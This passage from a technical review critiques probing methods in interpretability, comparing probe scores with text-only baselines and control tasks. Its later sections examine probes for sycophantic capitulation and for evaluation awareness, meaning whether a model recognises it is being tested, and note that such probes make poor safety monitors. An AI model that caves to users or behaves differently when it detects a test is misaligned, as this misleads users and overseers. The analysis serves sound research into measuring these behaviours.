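In this formula, $R^2$ is the probe's score on held-out data. $U_H$ is 0 when the probe does no better than the declared description and 1 when it extracts all the relevant information in the input. For labels such as true and false, Garg uses accuracy in place of $R^2$. The probe receives only the activations, so $U_H$ can understate what they add to $O$. A variant gives the probe both the activations and $O$, as in conditional probing.

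In practice the reference points have to be estimated. Garg fits several predictors to $O$ (a linear model, two kinds of boosted decision trees and a small neural network), picks the one that performs best on one part of the data, and scores it on another. The estimated floor is thus what someone could learn from $O$ with the probe's own training examples.

### A probe below the floor

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc and flips any line of the opponent's discs trapped between it and another of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on sequences of moves. They trained probes to predict whether each square is black, white or empty, and took the probes' success as evidence that the model keeps track of the board.

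Garg repeated the experiment with the released model and 1,000 games of random legal moves. Always guessing the most common state of a square gives an accuracy of 0.46, and a linear probe reaches 0.74. The floor uses a record of which player last placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but never computes a flip. It describes the board as it would look if discs kept their colour forever, and it reaches 0.80. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Hence

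$$U_H=\frac{0.74-0.80}{1-0.80}=-0.30$$

The linear probe's accuracy is therefore no evidence that the model computes flips. The deficit is partly due to comparing a linear probe with a nonlinear predictor, which set the floor of 0.80. With a linear predictor, the floor is 0.76 and the result is −0.07, so the probe still does no better than a prediction from the record of placements.

Othello-GPT's activations do encode the board, including the flips, but in a form that the first probe couldn't use. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels from black and white to "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player to move. With these labels, Garg's linear probe reaches 0.99 against a floor of 0.81 and recovers 92% of the headroom.

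The two encodings are related by exclusive-or, the same relation that makes negated adjectives hard to classify from word counts. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "theirs" on White's turn. A linear probe can't combine ownership and turn in this way, even if it can read each separately, but a probe that multiplies two linear readings can. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) tests such quadratic probes on a task that requires checking two tokens for agreement. They improve on linear probes by 17 to 20 points of AUROC in several sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. Garg's nonlinear probe reaches 0.89 on black and white, 45% of the headroom. A score below the floor may therefore result from the wrong probe, the wrong label or a missing representation.

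### Two ways to lose the headroom

Suppose the target depends on the declared description $O$ and a hidden variable $Z$, and the rest of the input, $X$, is evidence about $Z$. The headroom between the floor and the ceiling can vanish in two ways. The target may hardly depend on $Z$, which raises the floor to the ceiling. For example, if nearly every frustrated user in a dataset writes "this is useless", word counts alone predict frustration, and a probe's score can't show whether the model also infers the user's mood from subtler evidence. Alternatively, $X$ may reveal too little about $Z$, which lowers the ceiling to the floor. A one-line question about the capital of France contains no evidence of the user's age, so no probe can recover the age, whatever the model computes.

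Garg proves a bound for each case, with Δ for the headroom:

$$\Delta\le\frac{\mathbb E\left[L(O)^2\operatorname{Var}(Z\mid O)\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(T)},\qquad \Delta\le\frac{M^2\,\text{MI}(X;Z\mid O)}{2\operatorname{Var}(T)}$$

In the first, $L(O)$ is the fastest rate at which the target can change with $Z$ when $O$ is fixed. In the second, $M$ is the most the target can vary over all values of $Z$, and MI is the mutual information between $X$ and $Z$ given $O$. If either numerator is close to zero, the headroom is also close to zero.

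An experiment on small transformers shows why the distinction matters. The models receive the results of 32 simulated studies, each with an estimated effect and a sampling variance, and predict the overall effect. To weight the studies properly, they have to infer how much the true effects differ between studies, which is not given in the input. The probe's target is the logarithm of the total weight, and $O$ consists of the sampling variances alone. When Garg tests the largest model on noisier studies than it trained on, the probe's R² falls from 0.64 to 0.40 because the noisier data contain less information about the target. The ceiling, which is known exactly here, falls from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rises only from 0.01 to 0.09. The share of the headroom that the probe recovers rises from 78% to 82%, so the lower R² does not show that the representation deteriorated.

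The gain from conditional probing also drops by about half in this experiment, from 0.58 to 0.31. Without a ceiling, a reader comparing the probe only with a baseline would have attributed this drop to the model rather than to a limit of the data. The model's prediction error does rise, to about twice that of an estimator that knows the hidden variable, so a steady share of headroom doesn't guarantee that the model still performs well.

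### Places and dates

Garg applied the same method to three published claims about language models, starting with geography. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2's activations at the last token of a name to predict the coordinates of a place or the date of a person or event. The floor uses only the spelling of the name, represented as strings of two to four characters. All scores are R², and the last two columns assume a ceiling of 1.

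| Target | Floor from spelling | Probe, 7B | Probe, 70B | Share of headroom, 7B | Share of headroom, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
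| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

The probe on the 7B model has the same R², 0.79, for historical figures and for entertainment, but spelling accounts for most of it in one case and very little in the other.

At world scale, the spelling of a place's name predicts its location surprisingly well, but the probes predict it much better. People can't work out an unfamiliar town's coordinates from the letters in its name, so the additional accuracy presumably comes from what Llama-2 learned about places in training. In New York City, however, many of the names contain a borough or a street number, and the 70B model's score lies within the 95% interval of the floor (0.29 to 0.37). Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models might form a spatial model of the city, since the largest one did best. Garg points out that a larger model may just be better at using the borough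 names.

The 7B probe scores below the floor even though the name is in the model's input. Like the black-and-white Othello probe, it fails to extract information that a simpler method can get from the text.

### Truth and falsehood

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reported directions in activation space that separate true statements from false ones. A classifier that uses only word and character n-grams scores close to chance on most of the paper's datasets. It scores 0.46 on statements about which country a city is in, because the truth depends on how the city and country are paired, not on either name alone. But it scores 0.99 on statements that one number is larger than another, and 0.97 on the corresponding "smaller than" statements.

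The classifier can do this by scoring the number words. A bigram such as "than seventy" identifies the second number, so a linear model can add points for a large first number and subtract them for a large second one. The total is then positive exactly when the first number is larger. This may or may not count as a surface cue, since the classifier has in effect learned from the labels how to compare numbers. Either way, a probe could reach the same accuracy without a representation of truth.

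Testing on a different dataset is more informative. When trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", the n-gram classifier gets every statement wrong, because the n-grams that indicated a true statement now indicate a false one. A probe on Llama-2-13B gets 7% right, so it had evidently learned something close to "the first number is larger", whatever its relation to truth. The 70B model's probe scores 55%. Garg computes no normalised score here, because a "floor" far below chance reflects a reversed cue and can't measure what is predictable.

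Training on both number datasets makes that shortcut useless, because a large first number goes with truth in one dataset and falsehood in the other. Probes trained this way score 0.97 on Spanish–English translations in both models, while the n-gram classifier is at chance (0.49). Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations score 0.96 and 0.99 on negated translations, against a floor of 0.50. Without the negations in training, the 70B probe scores only 0.37 on the negated cities. The evidence for a general truth direction therefore comes from the probes trained on both statements and their opposites, whose scores are not explained by wording.

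### The user's age, gender and education

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and took their accuracy as evidence of an internal model of the user. One set of probes, applied after the model is asked about the user, scores 0.94 to 0.98. N-gram classifiers trained on the same conversations provide a text-only floor of 0.92 to 0.98, and each of the four probes scores within the 95% interval of its floor. A second set of probes, used for steering, scores below the floor on every attribute.

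Language models wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the attribute was meant to show in the text. The n-gram classifiers reach an accuracy of 0.91 to 0.98 from the user's turns alone. When Garg trained them on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so some of the cues came from the writing style of the model that played the user.

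Normalised scores are useless here because a floor of 0.97 leaves only 3 points of headroom. A probe on education that falls 4 points below the floor scores −1.17. The data can't settle the question either way. Llama-2-Chat may well track whom it is talking to, but a probe can't show this on a dataset in which the users say who they are.

### How far to trust the normalised scores

The framework comes from one paper by one independent researcher, and its exact tests use simulated data and transformers with fewer than a million parameters. For the published language-model probes, the ceiling is mostly an assumption. Predicting where a city lies takes knowledge that the probe's training examples can't supply, so Garg couldn't estimate the best possible score and set it to 1. If the true ceiling is lower, the probes recover a larger share of the headroom than the table shows. The floors are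 probably too low as well, since a better text classifier might extract more information from the spelling, and this makes the reported share too high. The sizes of these two opposing errors are unknown, so a share of 0.70 is better read as most of the headroom than as a precise 70%.

The choice of $O$ matters more than either error. In Othello, a floor that uses only the move number and the square's position scores 0.62, and the linear black-and-white probe then recovers 33% of the headroom. Adding whether the square was among the last four moves lowers this to 24%, and adding the record of placements gives the −30%. A researcher who picks the floor after seeing the probe's score can therefore get the verdict she wants. Garg recommends declaring $O$ beforehand and reporting a sequence of increasingly rich floors. The sequence has no natural end, though. A floor that simulated flips would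 score 1, leave no headroom, and no longer describe the surface.

### Recent comparisons of text with activations

For sycophancy, a classifier that uses only the text does nearly as well as the probe. In the dialogues in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees, and the user pushes back with a phrase like "No, that's not true." The probes predict whether the model's next reply gives in. The paper compares them with a TF-IDF classifier on the text of that reply, using AUROC for all scores.

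| Model and type of claim | TF-IDF | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, factual | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-12B, opinion | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinion | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The dataset's design makes a high text-only floor almost inevitable. The probe receives the activation at the end of a finished reply, which another language model had already cut down to the part that best showed whether the assistant had given in. A typical sycophantic reply from Gemma begins "You are absolutely right to challenge me! My apologies." The labels also come from a language model that read the same conversation. Baez and colleagues balanced the average length of the two classes, which removes one cue, and they acknowledge that the Gemma probe may rely partly on surface features. The Llama probe's 8-point lead on opinions is more substantial, although a text classifier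 that uses context might close it.

They also conclude that Gemma represents the two kinds of sycophancy similarly, partly because a probe trained on one kind works on the other. Stock apologies that occur in both datasets would produce the same result. The TF-IDF scores are all within-dataset, so they don't show whether a word-count classifier would transfer equally well. Applying the probe just before the reply begins would also create more headroom above the text baseline, because the reply and its apologies wouldn't exist yet.

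*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* takes its activations before the answer begins. In predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B will answer correctly, the probe beats the strongest of four baselines by 2.4 points over all questions and by 3.0 on questions from before the cutoff, but loses by 2.5 on obscure ones. All three differences are within the variation between cross-validation folds. The positive margins may also be inflated, because the probe's score is the best from 29 layers, while the baseline's is the best of only four.

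In predicting whether the model will refuse or confabulate (give a confident wrong answer), the probe beats the prompt baselines by 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B, but by only 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise. Llama's probe for correct answers, however, beats the prompt baselines by 21 to 25 points on two standard sets of trivia questions. The prompt can therefore predict a label almost as well as the probe does in one model but not in another, so researchers can't assume that a text baseline from one study holds in another.

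Queries written to mislead produce a gap of similar size. The probes in *Structured but Silent* predict whether a query needs outside information, whether it needs any processing, and whether it changes something in the world. One of the 220 misleading queries mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 USB-C cables, and asks how many cables the report lists. The word "current" suggests a live database, but the answer is in the query. When a query counts as correct only if all three predictions are right, the probes on four models beat the strongest of three baselines (TF-IDF, character n-grams and E5) by 20 to 24 points.

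The size of that gap depends partly on how misleading the queries are, since they are designed to defeat a classifier that learned to treat "current" as a sign that outside information is needed. A stronger text-only model would do much better, because the researchers kept only queries that Claude Sonnet 5 labeled correctly without seeing the intended answer. This doesn't count against their claim, because what a query requires is a property of the query, and the comparison only has to rule out classifiers that rely on its wording. It would count against a claim about the model's own plans, such as whether it is about to call a tool, because a strong text-only model might predict those just as well from the query.

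## Shuffled labels, control tasks and untrained networks

To build a text-only baseline, a researcher has to decide which cues it can use. Many papers instead report a control that is easier to build. They shuffle the labels, swap in an arbitrary task, or probe a network with random weights. These controls can expose a probe whose score comes from luck, its own capacity or the network's architecture, but a probe that relies on a surface confound can pass all of them.

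### Shuffled labels

A permutation test checks whether a probe could have reached its score by chance. The researcher keeps the activations, shuffles the labels among the examples, trains a new probe with the same settings, and scores it against the shuffled test labels. She repeats this $B$ times. If $s$ is the score with the real labels and $s_b$ the score on shuffle $b$, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b: s_b\ge s\}}{B+1}$$

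If the labels had nothing to do with the activations, the real labelling would be like any other random ordering, and with $B$ shuffles its score would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $B+1$ scores. It would come first with probability $1/(B+1)$, the smallest p-value the test can give. With 20 shuffles this is 1/21, or about 0.048. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries in the field, points out that the test is valid for any number of shuffles and that 20 are enough to get below 0.05. The p-value is 1/21 whether the real score beats all 20 shuffled scores by half a point or by 40.

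Picking the best of 33 layers requires a correction. The simplest is to pick the best layer within each shuffle too, and compare the best score on the real labels with the best scores from the shuffles. Dividing the 0.05 threshold by 33 also works, but a p-value that small requires at least 659 shuffles.

Suppose the researcher with the benchmark questions and user messages has removed the lettered options, but 95% of the benchmark questions are longer than 100 tokens and 95% of the user messages are shorter. A probe that uses only length scores 95%. Shuffling the labels removes the link between length and label, so the scores scatter around 50%. With 400 test examples, their standard deviation is about 2.5 points, and the best of 20 shuffles will rarely exceed 57%. The probe therefore passes with the smallest p-value that 20 shuffles allow. With 10,000 shuffles, the p-value would be about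 0.0001.

The test correctly rejects its null hypothesis here. The labels are related to the activations, because the activations encode length and length predicts the label. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, nearly every score of the probe on a 70B model beats shuffled labels, but a probe on a 1B model achieves much of the same accuracy from the same prompts.

### Control tasks

Shuffling individual labels produces a task that no probe can learn, so it can't show how much a probe could memorise. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks for this purpose. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary, with common tags more likely, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Dog" might be a preposition throughout the corpus. For a sentence $x_1,\dots,x_T$ the labels are

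$$f_{\text{control}}(x_{1:T})=\big(C(x_1),\dots,C(x_T)\big)$$

where $C$ is the random assignment. Context is irrelevant and the tags follow no rule, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{Acc}_{\text{real}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

The table gives their results in per cent for probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo.

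| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 20 points on the arbitrary one. Its accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, since the probe could have learned almost any assignment of tags to words. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain such probes, didn't help, and the selectivity of the 1,000-unit probe fell from 4.5 to 4.1.

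Selectivity measures how much a probe can memorise, but a probe can read a surface confound with hardly any memorising. Every prompt in her dataset is different, so giving each one a random label is the same as shuffling the labels. The length-reading probe therefore has a control accuracy of about 50% and a high selectivity of 45 points. Even for parts of speech, a probe can have high selectivity while reading little more than the word. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, reached 93.7% on the same corpus with a nonlinear probe on ELMo's context-free embeddings.

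Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) objected in *Probing via Prompting* that the control score depends both on the probe and on how clearly the representations encode word identity. They ran the same control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights, which should have given equal scores if only the probe mattered. Instead, a nonlinear probe scored 69.6% on GPT-2 and 45.7% on the random copy, and a linear probe scored 48.8% and 35.8%, evidently because training had made words easier to recognise.

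The conflict was sharper for their own method, which trains a short prefix of vectors that makes GPT-2 itself output the tag. It had the worst selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points against 24.4 and 40.8, but it did best on the untrained-network control, because it barely beat always guessing the most common tag.

Selectivity is still a fair way to compare probes on the same activations, but comparing it between layers or models is risky, because it can be higher in one layer merely because words are harder to identify there. ELMo's two contextual layers probably differ in this way. The linear probe is slightly more accurate on the lower layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the upper layer (31.4 points against 26.0), and Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read in the lower layer.

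### Description length

Voita and Titov proposed measuring the effort a probe needs to reach its score, instead of subtracting a second score from it. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. The sender can use a probe to compress them, but the receiver then needs the same probe, so the description length also includes the bits needed to convey it.

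Their online code avoids sending the probe's weights. For $n$ labels from $K$ classes, the sender fixes cut points $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=n$ and transmits the first $t_1$ labels without compression, at $\log_2 K$ bits each. Both sides then train the same probe on these labels and use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

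where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. If a few examples suffice to learn the rule, the later blocks are cheap. A second version, the variational code, charges for the weights directly, and it gave similar results.

On ELMo's embeddings, a nonlinear probe is more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), because each word's random tag is fixed, while its real tag sometimes depends on context. The online code still needs 302 kilobits for the control labels and only 173 for the real ones. On this layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order in eight of ten probe settings, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten. Description-length probes are still used, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

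Description length is, if anything, less suitable than accuracy for detecting surface confounds. A rule like "longer than 100 tokens" is simple enough for a probe to learn from a few examples, so a dataset with this confound would produce a very short code.

### Untrained networks

An untrained network has the model's architecture but random weights. If a probe does as well on it as on the trained model, nothing the model learned was necessary for the score.

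Such a probe often does surprisingly well. An untrained network still looks up a fixed vector for each token, and random vectors with hundreds of dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so a linear probe can tell the tokens apart. The residual stream carries these vectors to later layers. Attention with small random weights gives similar weight to all the tokens it can reach, so each position also receives something close to an average of the surrounding or preceding embeddings, which roughly records how often each token occurs. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues also covers untrained transformers.

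*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had not corrected for testing so many regions at once. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights, where a simple probe on the model's averaged activations for 300 sentences from film reviews predicts their sentiment better than chance.

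The paper calls this the easy case, because correcting for multiple comparisons removes it. The harder cases are effects that are large relative to chance but not relative to a randomised network. The salmon analogy doesn't fit these cases, because a dead salmon's brain contains no information about the photographs, whereas an untrained BERT's activations contain a lot about the sentence, including whether it contains the word "awful". A probe can therefore find a real relationship that survives the correction, but it would be a mistake to attribute that relationship to anything BERT has learned. The paper recommends comparing the trained network with several randomised copies, using the same formula for the p-value, and reports that this eliminates some of the false discoveries in probing and substantially shrinks the remaining effects.

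Untrained networks also preserve information about word order, which an average of embeddings loses. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, probed Pythia-6.9B at many points during its training. One task uses prompts such as "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", and the probe predicts whether the recipient is the first or the second name. Swapping the two roles leaves the words the same, so word counts can't separate the classes. The probe reaches 92.8% before any training, so the researchers don't attribute its early success on this task entirely to learning.

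An experiment by Voita and Titov shows how much context adds without any learning. They kept ELMo's trained embeddings and replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. For parts of speech, a probe scored 91.3% on the embeddings alone, 95.7% on the random layers and 97.8% on the trained first layer. The online codes took 462, 294 and 192 kilobits, so the random layers saved 62% as many bits over the embeddings as the trained layer did. Voita and Titov describe the gain from random layers as less than half of the gain from trained ones, which is true of their compression ratios but not of the bits saved. A rise above the layer-zero baseline can therefore come largely from access to neighbouring words.

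A probe that scores higher on a trained network than on an untrained one shows that training made the label easier to read, but training also makes surface features easier to read. The clearest case is the control task run by Li and colleagues. Its labels depend only on the word at that position, yet the nonlinear probe scores 24 points higher on trained GPT-2 than on untrained GPT-2.

An untrained network also has random embeddings, which don't place similar words close together. Leung's layer-zero probe needed that closeness to classify unseen adjectives perfectly, so with random embeddings it would probably score near 50%. A researcher who compared layer 20 only with an untrained network would see a gap of about 50 points and might take it as evidence of an internal state, although vocabulary explains all of it.

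### Shuffling within the confound

A full shuffle fails on the length example because it breaks every link between the labels and the prompts, including the link with length. A better control keeps the suspected confound tied to the label and randomises the rest. The researcher can sort her prompts into bins by length and shuffle labels only within each bin. After each shuffle, 95% of the long prompts are still labelled as benchmark questions, so a probe that uses only length scores about 95% on both real and shuffled labels. If the probe scores 99% on the real labels, length leaves only 4 points unexplained.

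If every long prompt were a benchmark question and every short one a user message, shuffling labels within length bins would change nothing and the p-value would be 1. That result is correct because such a dataset can't separate length from test awareness. Length may still predict the label within a wide bin, but a very narrow bin may contain only one label, which leaves nothing to shuffle.

He and colleagues used this kind of shuffle on the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary item and turns the final activation into a score for each item. They probed these rows rather than activations, but the logic is the same. In Pythia-160M, they trained probes to detect 35 categories of meaning, such as nouns for animals. A rare or capitalised word may be recognisable from its row whatever it means, so they shuffled category labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length and type.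 They also matched the length of the row vector and whether the token begins with a space.

The median accuracy rises from 0.499 at initialisation to 0.874 at the end of training. From step 1,000 of 143,000 onward, accuracy in all 35 categories exceeds the 95th percentile of each category's 20 shuffles, whereas about two categories would do so by chance.

One of these successes was spurious. The category of nouns for relations had only 24 tokens, from 14 words, because variants such as "dog", "Dog" and "DOG" count as separate tokens. Some variants of a word were in the training set and others in the test set. When He and colleagues kept all variants of a word on the same side, accuracy for this category fell to 0.500 at every checkpoint, while the median over all categories fell only to 0.841. The shuffled labels hadn't revealed the leak because variants of the same word received different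 labels, so the shuffled probes couldn't benefit from the overlap. Shuffling within bins controls for the features that define the bins, but not for leaks between training and test data.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, applied the idea to position. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve problems from 25 tasks step by step. They copied the activation at each token of the written reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" if it didn't. Their probes predicted this label from the activation with an average AUROC of 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen.

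Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a token's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this. The origin control is a control task that uses positions instead of words, assigning one random label to all activations at the same position. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate.

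| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUROC, origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| AUROC, within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity, origin | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, within position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control shows that the probes can read position to some extent. The within-position control shows that this helps very little with the actual task. The second control is more relevant, because a confound matters only to the extent that it predicts the real label. Within-position selectivity is above zero for all 50 combinations of model and task, although it is only 0.042 for Qwen on causal judgement questions.

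Position therefore doesn't explain the result, but differences between questions might. The shuffle swaps labels between questions, some of which are easier than others, so a probe that detects a question's difficulty would do well on the real labels and lose this advantage after the shuffle. The shuffle also doesn't control for token type. An activation at the number that ends a calculation may be more likely to recover the answer than one at a comma. Shuffling labels within each question, or among tokens of the same type, would test these explanations.

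### What each control rules out

He and colleagues pair each of their controls with the one alternative explanation it addresses, and the same can be done for the controls above. None of them isolates learned similarity between words, as the layer-zero baseline does, or accounts for the uneven geometry of activations, for which researchers use random directions.

| Control | Explanation it excludes | What a probe can still be reading |
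|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Luck, overfitting | Any cue that goes with the label |
| Control task | A probe flexible enough to memorise arbitrary labels | Any cue simple enough to need no memorising |
| Description length | A rule that takes many weights or examples to learn | Simple cues, which give the shortest codes |
| Untrained network | Architecture and random mixing of tokens | Words and formats that training made easier to read |
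| Shuffle within bins | The features that define the bins | Every other feature, and overlap between training and test data |
| Shuffle within positions | Position in the chain of thought | Difficulty of the question, type of token |

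## Datasets that separate the state from the surface

When a cue always goes with the label, shuffling within bins can't separate the two, so the researcher has to change the data. She can write pairs of texts that differ as little as possible, combine every format with every label, or test the probe on texts where the cue is missing or reversed. Using regression to subtract the cue from the activations also requires data in which the cue and label sometimes disagree, so it can't replace these changes.

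### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ only in what determines the label. Topic, length and template are then the same in both classes, but the words that differ are still a surface feature. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), for example, trains a toxicity probe on toxic sentences and their detoxified versions, and argues that the probe "strictly isolates the latent intent to harm" because both versions have the same topic. But detoxifying a sentence usually removes its insults and swear words, so a classifier that counts words would probably do well too.

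Pairs are more informative when both members contain the same words, like the two sentences about the child, the spoon and the cupcake. Few concepts allow such pairs. For the others, the researcher can word the difference in many ways and keep some of the wordings for the test set, preferably ones by a different writer. Abdelwahab and colleagues generated all their pairs about ambition with one language model and one prompt, and they warn that their test accuracy may not reflect how well the probes generalise to truly unseen data.

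### Crossing format with context

Probes for evaluation awareness, as researchers call awareness of being tested, typically train on benchmark questions and chat messages, which differ in format as well as in purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the two separately. Her dataset crosses context (a test of the model, or a request for help) with format (a rigid benchmark template, or free text), which gives four cells:

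- The test questions in benchmark format come from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which cover general knowledge, school science and school mathematics.
- The free-text requests for help are opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had with ChatGPT.
- The requests in benchmark format are ShareGPT messages that DeepSeek-V3, a language model, rewrote as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. Devbunova used only messages that fit such a template.
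- The free-text test prompts are opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogues.

Length was a confound in the raw data, since the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the ShareGPT messages 113. Devbunova removed it by histogram matching. She divided the benchmark lengths into 30 percentile bins and drew as many ShareGPT messages from each bin as it had benchmark questions. This left 1,076 prompts on each side with nearly the same distribution of lengths. As a result, the remaining ShareGPT messages are much longer than typical ones.

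She then trained probes on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As in earlier work, she trained the standard probe on only two of the four cells, to separate benchmark questions from free-text requests. She trained the paired probe on all four, with both kinds of test prompt in one class and both kinds of request in the other. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classifies as "evaluation" at layer 24.

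| Context and format | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, free text | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Request, free text | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request, benchmark format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classifies by format in both cells left out of its training data. Results at other layers are almost the same. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the messages in a formal, academic tone but kept them as free text, the probe classified about 0% of them as "evaluation", so it responds to the template rather than the register. The 94.5% figure for multiple-choice rewrites depends on how Devbunova cleaned the data. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes answered the question it had written, and with those answers left in, the figure was 55 to 70%.

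### Whether the paired probe learned context

Devbunova takes the drop from 94.5% to 7.2% as a sign that a probe can learn context once format no longer predicts the label. She acknowledges in her limitations section that some cells rely on proxies. This matters more than it may seem, because crossing removed the format confound but the source of a prompt still determines its label. Prompts from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K and MuTual are all labelled as tests, while those from ShareGPT are all labelled as requests. She evaluated the paired probe on a random 20% of the same pool, so a probe that had learned to recognise the sources would score as well as one that had learned context.

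A linear probe can do this without a single direction for context. With 4,096 weights, it can combine one cue that separates MuTual from ShareGPT with another that separates real benchmark questions from DeepSeek-V3's rewrites. Length can also help, because Devbunova matched it only between the two cells of the standard contrast. The test prompts are shorter within each format. MuTual lines are shorter than ShareGPT messages, and real benchmark questions are slightly shorter than the rewritten requests. The length difference among benchmark-format prompts is too small to explain most of the result, but the matching was meant to remove this cue.

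The labels are also a problem. The paired probe can only use what is in the text, and it isn't obvious what in a rewritten request could reveal that it began as a request. DeepSeek-V3 had turned it into a benchmark question, and a person would probably take it for one. The remaining cues are the kind of topic that users ask about, DeepSeek-V3's phrasing and small differences in layout. Similarly, the opening line of a dialogue hardly looks like a test without the rest of the dialogue or a question about it, so the paired probe's 100% on MuTual is easier to explain by the style of MuTual's dialogues.

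Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. Both probes classified 0% of them as "evaluation", and she concludes that such probes should not serve as general safety monitors. The result also means that the paired probe failed to detect evaluation prompts from new sources. The model may not recognise a bare harmful request as a test, in which case the probe would have read the model's state correctly even though its output didn't match the label. Either way, there is no evidence that the paired probe works beyond the sources it was trained on.

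In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked the models themselves to classify the prompts in the same four-cell dataset. The best of 32 runs reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Devbunova probed, scored 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.491, about chance, on this dataset. It correctly classified over 90% of the benchmark-format tests but almost none of the benchmark-format requests.

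The model's own answers follow the same pattern as the standard probe on these two cells. If evaluation awareness means that the model takes a prompt for a test, the standard probe's 94.5% may not be an error. But a format detector would produce the same numbers, so they don't show that the probe detects evaluation awareness. The model's answers do show that the origin of a prompt is a poor label for what the model takes it to be.

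Nayan and colleagues nevertheless argue that models have a representation of evaluation that does not depend on format. They trained a probe on questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset about whether a text comes from a test or from deployment, then tested it on rewritten held-out questions. The rewrites lowered Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 0.575 to 0.338, while the probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. But a rewrite that preserves the meaning also preserves the topic and probably many of the words, and the probe could still rely on these. The experiment therefore shows robustness to rewording, which is much weaker than robustness to a reversal of format.

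### Matched pairs for training, unmatched data for testing

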